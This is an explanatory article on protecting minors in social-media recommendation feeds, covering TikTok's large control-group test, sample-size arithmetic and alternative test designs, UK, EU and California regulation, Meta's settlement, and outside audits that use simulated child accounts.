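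A stronger defence is that TikTok did not know whether the change worked. Safety measures can fail or backfire. The non-personalised feed in Kalra's experiment, for instance, showed some users more toxic posts. Without a control group, a platform can credit its filter for a drop in harmful posts that was due to a quiet news month, and may then stop looking for something better.

That defence justifies a comparison, but not one this large or long. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* points out that Google first tries new features on small groups, and that giving a change to 90% of users suggests TikTok already thought it was promising. The commentary also asks whether TikTok would have rolled the change back if engagement had fallen. It acknowledges that engagement may have been only one consideration, and that users with the new version probably still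 saw some depressing videos.

### What the size of a test can reveal

Whether a feature protects people and what it costs the platform are different questions, and they need very different numbers of users. For two equal groups, a standard formula gives the number needed in each:

n ≈ 15.7 · σ²/d²

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome between users. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size d, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. With invented but plausible figures:

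| Outcome | Difference to detect | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a feed on melancholy themes (σ = 15 points) | 10% against 8% | About 900 |
| Daily viewing time, averaging 90 minutes (σ = 60 minutes) | A fall of 0.1% | About 7 million |
| A serious harm that affects 1 user in 10,000 | A fall of one-fifth | About 3.5 million |

A platform needs only a few thousand people to test whether a cap reduces repetition. Even separate results for 50 languages and age groups would require only 45,000 people in the control group. Millions are necessary only to detect tiny changes in engagement or rare harms. Under the same assumptions, a control group of 15 million compared with 135 million other users could detect a change in viewing time of about three seconds a day.

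A safety test has to be large to measure rare harms, which TikTok might say matter most, but it succeeds only if those harms occur. In the last row of the table, the control group would suffer about 70 more cases than the protected group. A platform that suspects a protection will prevent serious harm to children should not wait for those extra cases to confirm it.

There can be good reasons to measure engagement when testing a protection. Managers may block a protection because they fear a heavy loss, and a test can prove them wrong. Nextdoor's filter, for example, produced no significant change in visits. A sharp fall in use may also mean that a filter is blocking harmless videos or sending teenagers to apps with no filter. A test with 900 users in each group would detect a drop of about eight minutes a day, or 9%, which is enough to rule out a disastrous loss.

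Finding a loss of 0.1% is useful mainly if a platform would weaken the protection to recover it. TikTok may make such trades, since it allegedly set a limit on how much viewing time it would lose to its screen-time dashboard. A platform that would keep the protection anyway has no good reason to withhold it from millions of people to get a precise estimate.

### Designs that leave fewer children unprotected

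The simplest change is to give the protection to all minors and keep only adults in the control group. This measures the effect on adults, which is good evidence that the software works as intended but weaker evidence about teenagers, who may watch different things and respond differently. This approach also depends on knowing who is a minor. If one in ten users is under 18 and the age check misses 5% of them, a control group of 15 million would still include about 75,000 minors. The former TikTok team leader also suggested leaving the most dangerous subjects out of the test. Everyone, including those minors, would then have the protection against repeated suicide videos, but the test could measure the protection's effect only on milder themes.

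A platform can also introduce a protection in stages, giving it to groups of users in random order. If ten equal groups receive it on ten successive days, users wait 4.5 days on average, and the platform can compare those who have the protection with those still waiting. A rollout this short can show whether a cap reduces repetition, because a cap takes effect within one session. Changes in mood or habits over months would be missed, since no comparison group remains after the last group receives the protection.

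A small sample of fixed size suits questions that need more time. Before the test starts, the platform writes down the outcome it will measure, the smallest difference that matters and the end date. This prevents a one-week test from running for a year because nobody switched it off. The sample will miss small effects and rare harms. It also doesn't guarantee the safety of the children in it, and a sample that is small relative to the platform can still leave 900 children unprotected.

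Stopping rules limit what can happen to those children. One kind ends the whole test early when the evidence is clear. The platform has to account for repeated checking, because checking the results five times at the usual 5% significance level raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. In a safety test, though, that higher chance is acceptable if the platform responds to an alarm by giving everybody the protection.

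A second kind of rule applies to each user individually. For example, the system could switch the protection on for anyone whose last 200 videos included more than 100 on sad or distressing themes. A child who watched 540 videos a day, nearly three-quarters of them on such themes, would probably trigger it on the first day. The rule removes the most exposed users from the control group, so the test can't measure how bad their feeds would become without protection. The platform can instead compare how many people in each group reach the trigger. The rule also requires software that recognises these themes reliably during the test, which is harder than recognising them in a review a year later.

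Simulated accounts can test a protection without exposing anyone to unsuitable content. Software can pose as a 13-year-old who finishes melancholy videos and skips the rest, once with the protection on and once with it off. If results vary by ten percentage points between runs, about 175 accounts on each version are enough to detect a difference of three points. The platform can also script extreme behaviour that it could not ethically ask of a child. But a script has no moods and does not get bored, so these tests measure what the recommender delivers, not how a teenager feels or whether they come back. The tests are also only as realistic as the script. It makes sense to start with simulated accounts and involve real users only for questions that simulation leaves open.

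Comparing two working protections, such as a cap of two in ten and a cap of one in ten, also gives every user a protection. It shows which cap is better, but not whether either is better than no cap.

A reviewer who does not answer to the team whose numbers are at stake has to decide whether a test is worth running, since none of these designs settles that. In medicine, an ethics committee asks whether there is genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better and whether participants have agreed to take part. TikTok's users had no such choice, and a trust and safety team leader reportedly didn't know about the test. For the refresh tool, an employee allegedly objected and the tests went ahead, so reviewers need the power to refuse. They should ask what the platform will do differently after each possible result. If the only change it might make is to weaken the protection to recover viewing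 time, they should refuse a test on minors.

Reviewers could also require the platform to publish the size, length and results of each test. If TikTok published evidence that its change had halved harmful repetition, other platforms would have less reason to withhold a similar protection from a control group.

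## Legal limits on minors' feeds, and what outside tests find

Platforms used to set the limits on children's feeds, but regulators and courts now set some of them. Their rules apply to different parts of the recommender. The UK's children's safety codes govern which items the algorithm may choose, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes platforms responsible for the risks those choices create. California's AB 1709 will restrict personalisation itself for users under 16 unless a court blocks it. Meta has agreed in a settlement with most US states to offer teenagers a feed without personalisation.

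| Rules | What the platform must do | Kind of limit | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK children's codes | Filter harmful content out of children's feeds | Hard for the worst content, softer for some of the rest | In force |
| EU Digital Services Act | Assess risks to minors and reduce them | Soft, with no set threshold | In force; preliminary findings against TikTok |
| California's AB 1709 | Stop offering under-16s personalised feeds and autoplay | Hard, but on personalisation, not content | Due to start on 1 January 2027; three companies have sued |
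| Meta's settlement | Offer teenagers a non-personalised feed | Neither, because the teenager chooses | In effect |

### Filtering rules in the UK

In 2024, Ofcom proposed children's codes that would require services with a recommender and a higher risk of harmful content to "filter out the most harmful content from children's feeds" and make other harmful content less visible. The filter is a hard limit, or mask, while reducing visibility is a soft limit that only changes the ranking. If a platform halved the score of the horror clip in the 13-year-old's feed, the clip would still rank above the cartoon, by 0.45 to 0.30.

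Ofcom published the final codes in April 2025. According to SCL's *Ofcom publishes final guidance on protecting children under Online Safety Act 2023*, any provider whose recommender poses a medium or high risk must "configure their algorithms to filter out harmful content from children's feeds". Platforms must prevent children from encountering pornography and the worst material on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. They must also protect children from violent, hateful or abusive material, bullying and dangerous challenges.

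In *Online platforms can expect focus on algorithms under UK child safety codes*, Figueiredo (2025) reports that a senior Ofcom official said platforms must be more "precautionary" and that filtering only content that has already been flagged is not enough. A platform that treats an unlabelled upload's missing rating as 0 would satisfy a rule about flagged videos, but would hardly be precautionary. The term is too vague on its own to determine whether an upload with a risk score of 0.12 may appear.

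According to a UK government memorandum, a provider that follows all the relevant measures in a code counts as having met the corresponding duties under the Online Safety Act. The codes therefore mainly regulate methods, so a platform could run the required filter, miss 5% of unsuitable videos and still comply. That is reasonable, since no classifier catches everything and a platform liable for every miss would block anything doubtful. But it means somebody has to check how well the filters work.

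Ofcom's survey of children shows little sign of improvement since the rules took effect. About seven in ten 11- to 17-year-olds reported coming across harmful material both before and after, according to Techwalla's *Ofcom Says TikTok YouTube Child Safety Measures Fall Short*. Personalised feeds accounted for 37% of this exposure before and 35% after. On TikTok, 53% of the children reported seeing harmful content, compared with 36% on YouTube and 34% on Instagram.

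The seven-in-ten figure is a crude measure, though, because it counts a child who sees three harmful videos a month the same as one who sees ten. Filters could therefore remove most of the harmful videos and hardly change the figure.

In July 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into whether TikTok is protecting children as the law requires, particularly in how it checks ages. TikTok said it was "confident" that it met its obligations and pointed to its "advanced age inference technologies". Kate Davies, a director at Ofcom, replied that inferring age from behaviour "is not in our guidance as an effective method of age check" (ChinaTechNews.com, *TikTok's child safety measures*, 2026). Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of revenue. The UK government has also announced a ban on social media for under-16s (LaCasse, *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*), and the ban would make age checks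 even more important.

### Risk duties in the EU

Article 28 of the DSA requires platforms accessible to minors to take "appropriate and proportionate measures to ensure a high level of privacy, safety, and security" for them. Only micro and small enterprises are exempt (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). In July 2025 the European Commission added more than 60 pages of guidelines. Their recommendations include making minors' accounts private by default and changing recommender systems to reduce exposure to harmful content.

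The guidelines are not legally binding, and the article itself is very vague, as Dreyer points out in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*. An engineer could not turn "a high level of safety" into a permitted set F(x) or a threshold τ. A platform could also use the word "proportionate" to argue that a stricter filter would be too great a burden for the protection it gives.

One advantage of the vagueness is that a general duty to reduce risk, unlike a list of forbidden categories, can cover harm that builds up from permitted videos.

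### The case about TikTok's recommendations

The Commission used the DSA in this way on 6 November 2026, when it preliminarily found that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor sufficiently reduced the risk of "rabbit holes", meaning long runs of similar videos on subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that, as far as officials knew, no other regulator had brought such a case against an engagement-based recommender.

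Investigators chose to focus on videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos. A mask that judges each video separately would let them all through, but the alleged harm comes from sequences of hundreds or even thousands of them.

The Commission obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. One official said the team had not needed the exact algorithm. The Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for them, but this also prevents outside researchers from checking them.

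According to the press release, when somebody repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, the system treats this as "positive signs of interest" and recommends more. This fairly describes any learning system that is rewarded when people watch. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) reports that TikTok disputes the findings.

TikTok has tools for breaking up such runs, but the Commission found that its "dispersion" techniques for varying the feed are ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. The finding on refreshing fits Massachusetts's allegation that a reset lasts for only 200 videos. The finding on dispersion also raises doubts about how much other users gained from the protection that TikTok withheld from its control group, though TikTok may have changed its methods since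 2021.

The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. This would change the reward but not the permitted set. If a 13-year-old had asked for cartoons and football, the horror clip's long viewing time would not make the learner more likely to recommend it. However, most people rarely state their preferences, so the learner would have less data. A teenager with an eating disorder might also well ask for weight-loss videos, and an exposure cap would protect that teenager more directly.

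These findings are not final, and TikTok can examine the evidence and respond. If the Commission confirms the breach, TikTok faces a fine of up to 6% of its global annual revenue. The Commission had already issued two other sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. In February it criticised infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In July it objected that minors could make their accounts public, and that TikTok could recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user (IDPC, *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026).

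Officials called the November case a "scene setter" for the KIDS Act, a law the Commission proposed in September 2026. The act would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. A ranking formula that gave viewing time 99% of the weight and other signals 1% would comply, so the rule would have little effect unless it set a minimum weight for those other signals.

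The same proposal would bar children under 13 from social media accounts and those under 15 from opening one independently. Children aged 13 and 14 could have only a "mini account" through a parent, with an hour of screen time a day. The proposal needs the support of the European Parliament and the member states to become law, as Smalley (2026) reports in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*.

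### California's ban on personalised feeds

An earlier version of California's AB 1709 would have stopped platforms from "allowing children under 16 years of age to create or maintain accounts", according to a Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, worked with lawmakers to change it so that young people could stay on the platforms. The amended law instead prohibits platforms from offering users under 16 "addictive features", including personalised feeds and autoplay.

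The state Senate passed the bill by 39 votes to 0 on 31 August, according to Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group that co-sponsored it. It became law on 10 September (GovBuddy, 2026). From 1 January 2027, fines can reach $50,000 for each affected minor, according to *Meta sues California to block under-16 feed and autoplay ban* (Rijo, 2026).

The ban on personalisation is a hard limit, so a platform cannot justify a personalised feed by how much a child enjoys it. But the ban does not itself exclude any video. Without a mask to remove unsuitable videos, a feed of the most watched videos would still put the horror clip first.

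Google, Meta and TikTok sued in early November. They argue that the law overrides their editorial discretion and parents' choices, according to The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026). Meta also says its own two-hour daily limit for teenagers protects them better. That limit reduces how much a teenager watches, which at 30 seconds a video could be 240 videos a day, but it doesn't change what the feed contains.

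A federal judge has already refused to block a California law on personalised feeds, apparently the earlier SB 976, because Google, Meta and TikTok had not shown that it infringed their First Amendment right to free speech (Law360, *Google, Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law*). Federal courts were still hearing the challenges to AB 1709 in mid-November (Calvert, 2026, *Banning Personalized Social Media Content Feeds for Minors Is Unproductive and Misguided*).

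### The feed and the auditor in Meta's settlement

Meta settled with the states less than ten days into a trial in Oakland, California, and admitted no wrongdoing. It will pay up to $17.1 billion, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). Meta guarantees $12 billion of this. Bansal and Hendrix explain that roughly another $5 billion depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap come under similar obligations. If they do, Meta will also tighten its daily time limit and extend its night-time block on teenagers' access. The condition reduces Meta's risk of losing teenagers to less restricted apps.

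Apart from the age checks, the main change to recommendations is that teenagers can switch to a chronological feed without personalisation. Instagram introduced this opt-out in the US in December. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group, said young people had demanded such protections for years. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group, objected that the settlement relies too much on parental controls and leaves the default algorithms unchanged.

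Jain's objection is strong because few people turn on protections that are off by default. If one teenager in 20 chose the chronological feed, nothing would change for the other 19. The teenagers who see the longest runs of melancholy videos may also be the least likely to switch, because the personalised feed gives them what they keep watching.

The auditor could reveal much more than any outside researcher because it will have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on the choice of auditor, which can take concerns directly to the committee. Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding. Since the reports may stay confidential, the public will still have to rely largely on outside tests.

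### How an outside test works

A researcher without access to a platform's data can pretend to be a child and record what appears. A careful test of a feed runs like this:

1. The researchers write down what will count as harmful and how many videos they will collect.
2. They open new accounts on clean devices, with a birth date that makes the user 13. They also open comparison accounts that differ in one respect only.
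3. Each account follows a fixed script. It might watch every melancholy video to the end and skip everything else after two seconds.
4. The researchers record every video that the platform recommends, including the ones the script skips.
5. Two people label the videos without knowing which account received them, and the researchers report how often they agree.

Testers can measure how much a platform's age protections do by comparing a test account registered as a child's with one that follows the same script but has an adult's birth date. To measure how strongly the feed follows what a child watches, they can compare accounts with the same age but different scripts.

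Several accounts are much better than one with a long history, because a learner that has found what holds an account's attention will keep repeating it. If each account contributes m videos, out of n in total, and ρ measures how alike the videos within an account are, the test is worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent observations. With ρ = 0.1, ten accounts with 100 videos each give the equivalent of about 92 observations, whereas 100 accounts with ten videos each give about 526. However, short histories can miss a rabbit hole that takes 50 videos to form, so the researchers need enough accounts and enough videos on each.

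### What recent tests found

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, published a test of YouTube in July 2026. Using one profile set up as a 13-year-old girl in the UK, the researchers viewed ten potentially harmful videos about dieting and body image, then examined the next 100 videos YouTube suggested. Citi Newsroom reports that one in ten was harmful eating-disorder content. Geekweek Interia's *Nowe przepisy nie wystarczyły* reports that the share had been a quarter two years earlier.

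*YouTube has fewer eating disorder recommendations after regulation, group says* (MLex, 2026) reports that the share of recommendations about eating disorders fell from one in three to one in nine across accounts in the UK, the EU and the US. YouTube did not consistently show its crisis-help panels. The company responded that users' safety was its "top priority" (Howse, 2026, *YouTube calls safety 'top priority' after study into child eating-disorder content*).

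The UK figure is based on only 100 recommendations, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 6% and 17%. The real uncertainty is wider because videos suggested to one profile tend to resemble each other. According to CBS News, the 2024 test of a US profile used 100 searches for terms common among people with eating disorders and examined 1,000 suggestions. The fall from a third to a ninth is still too large to dismiss as noise if the scripts and the definition of "harmful" stayed the same.

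CCDH suggested that regulation and YouTube's own changes may both have helped, but the tests cannot separate their effects. Accounts in the US, where neither the DSA nor the UK's Online Safety Act applies, gave results similar to those in the UK. YouTube may have changed its system worldwide because of the European rules, or for other reasons.

This improvement does not contradict Ofcom's survey. CCDH tested a single subject on one platform, using accounts that had deliberately shown an interest in that subject, while Ofcom asked children about all kinds of harm on every app they use.

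In a broader audit published in June 2026, *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, researchers at New York University and Northeastern University tested 86 safety features that Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube had advertised. They used accounts with minors' birth dates, as well as accounts for adults aged 25 or over to test the restrictions on contact with children, according to Egypt Independent. The tests covered a child using an app normally, a teenager trying to get around a feature, and an adult trying to contact a teenager.

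Northeastern University gives most of the results. The figure for features that were only buried follows by subtraction:

| Result | Features |
|---|---|
| Worked | 35 |
| Broken | 22 |
| Broken and also buried in the settings | 12 |
| Buried only | 8 |
| Missing | 9 |

In total, 51 of the 86 features failed, or 59%. If the eight that were only hard to find did not count as failures, the rate would be exactly 50%. "Broken" includes features that a teenager could get around with trivial effort, so some of them may still protect a child who does not try to get around them.

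Snapchat let adults send message requests to children they did not know, according to The Star's *Many child safety features on social apps don't work, report finds* (2026). Instagram advertises a prompt that asks users to reconsider an abusive comment, but the prompt did not appear when a test account clearly bullied another teenager.

MobileSyrup gives feature failure rates of 50% for TikTok, 55% for YouTube, 66% for Instagram and 73% for Snapchat. The platforms average about 21 features each, so the gap between TikTok and YouTube is roughly one feature. The rates also count every feature equally, although a failed content filter matters far more than a missing reminder.

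Many of the audited safety features are unrelated to recommendations, so the audit doesn't measure how many unsuitable videos children see. But some of the failures let accounts get past restrictions on content about self-harm and eating disorders, according to NYU's *Many Child Safety Features on Social Apps Don't Work, Report Finds*. One of the report's five authors is Arturo Béjar, the former Meta director who testified against the company, which is a reason to look closely at how the team defined failure. Anyone with test accounts can repeat most of the checks, though.

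Laura Edelson, another author, discussed the results in October in Children and Screens' *Do Social Media Child Safety and Content Moderation Features Work?*. She argues that moderation filters fail to stop harmful posts before young users see them, and that some of the changes required by Meta's August settlements may do little to reduce harm. She advises that children's accounts carry their real age, even if the protections are only partly effective.

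### What simulated accounts miss

A simulated account can prove that a platform can show a child a particular video, but it cannot measure how often real children see such videos. The CCDH profile began with ten videos on dieting and body image, which most 13-year-olds do not. The one-in-ten figure therefore estimates what happens to a child who is already interested in those topics, and is a poor estimate of the average.

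Such tests can also make a platform look safer than it is. The researchers usually enter a child's birth date, which switches on every protection. Many real children claim to be adults, and their accounts may get no mask. Separate test accounts that state an adult age but behave like children would show how quickly the platform detects likely children.

New accounts also lack the friends, messages and years of viewing history that shape a real user's feed. A platform may detect that an account is automated and treat it differently, either to block bots or to do well in the test.

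Better evidence would come from children's real feeds, shared with their and their parents' consent, or from the company's internal records. Edelson calls for more access to such data. The auditor of Meta's settlement could, for example, check whether simulated accounts receive the same share of harmful videos as real accounts with similar viewing habits. If they did, outsiders could place much more trust in tests that use simulated accounts.

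### Would children be safer without personalisation?

Switching personalisation off would do most for the teenagers whom the learner has worst misjudged. Suppose 5% of an app's videos are melancholy, and 100 teenagers each watch 200 videos a day. Personalisation gives ten of them feeds that are 70% melancholy and the other 90 feeds that are 1% melancholy. Showing everybody a random mix would change their daily exposure as follows:

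| | Personalised feed | Random mix |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the ten | 140 melancholy videos | 10 |
| Each of the 90 | 2 melancholy videos | 10 |
| All 100 together | 1,580 melancholy videos | 1,000 |

Most of the teenagers see more sad videos than before, but none of them sees 140 a day. Since the harm comes from repetition, this is probably a good trade-off.

The same change is much less attractive for content that no child should see. If a mask lets some pornography through, a random mix spreads it across all the children, including those whose personalised feeds would have kept showing cartoons. Random delivery spread toxic posts in much the same way in Kalra's experiment. A chronological feed of accounts that a teenager follows leaves out randomly chosen posts, but it still shows every post from a followed account that promotes starvation.

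Personalisation is also useful to teenagers with uncommon interests or needs. A personalised feed can show a gay teenager in a small town videos by people in the same position, or show someone recovering from an eating disorder a helpful channel they may never think to search for. Teenagers who find a feed dull may also go elsewhere, as some of Kalra's users did, though they have fewer alternatives if a law covers every large platform.

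The free speech objection depends on whether choosing videos for a child counts as expression by the platform. A company that decides horror clips are unsuitable for 13-year-olds is making an editorial judgment, much as a newspaper does. A learner that promotes whatever keeps each user watching is less clearly making such a judgment, and the internal description of TikTok's algorithm as one that "doesn't care about the content" does not help the companies' case. A ban on personalisation would also be easier to defend in court than a law telling US platforms which legal videos to hide, because it treats all subjects alike instead of singling out speech by its content.

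EFF also objects, on behalf of users. It argues that the amended AB 1709 is still a ban on social media for under-16s and threatens the privacy and free speech of all Californians. The privacy concern is well founded, for the same reason as with Meta's age checks. Calling the law a ban seems overstated if young people can keep their accounts, search for what they want and follow whom they like, though a platform might decide that a separate service for them isn't worth the money.

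An exposure cap would in principle be better than a ban on personalisation, since it would stop the long runs of sad videos and still let the feed learn about interests such as football. But a cap works only if the platform's software recognises the theme and the platform applies the limit honestly, and outsiders have to label hundreds of videos to check either. A ban is far easier to verify. Researchers can open two sets of accounts for 13-year-olds and have one set watch only cartoons and the other only sad videos. If the feeds then diverge, the platform is still personalising them, and researchers can show this without having to agree on what counts as sad.
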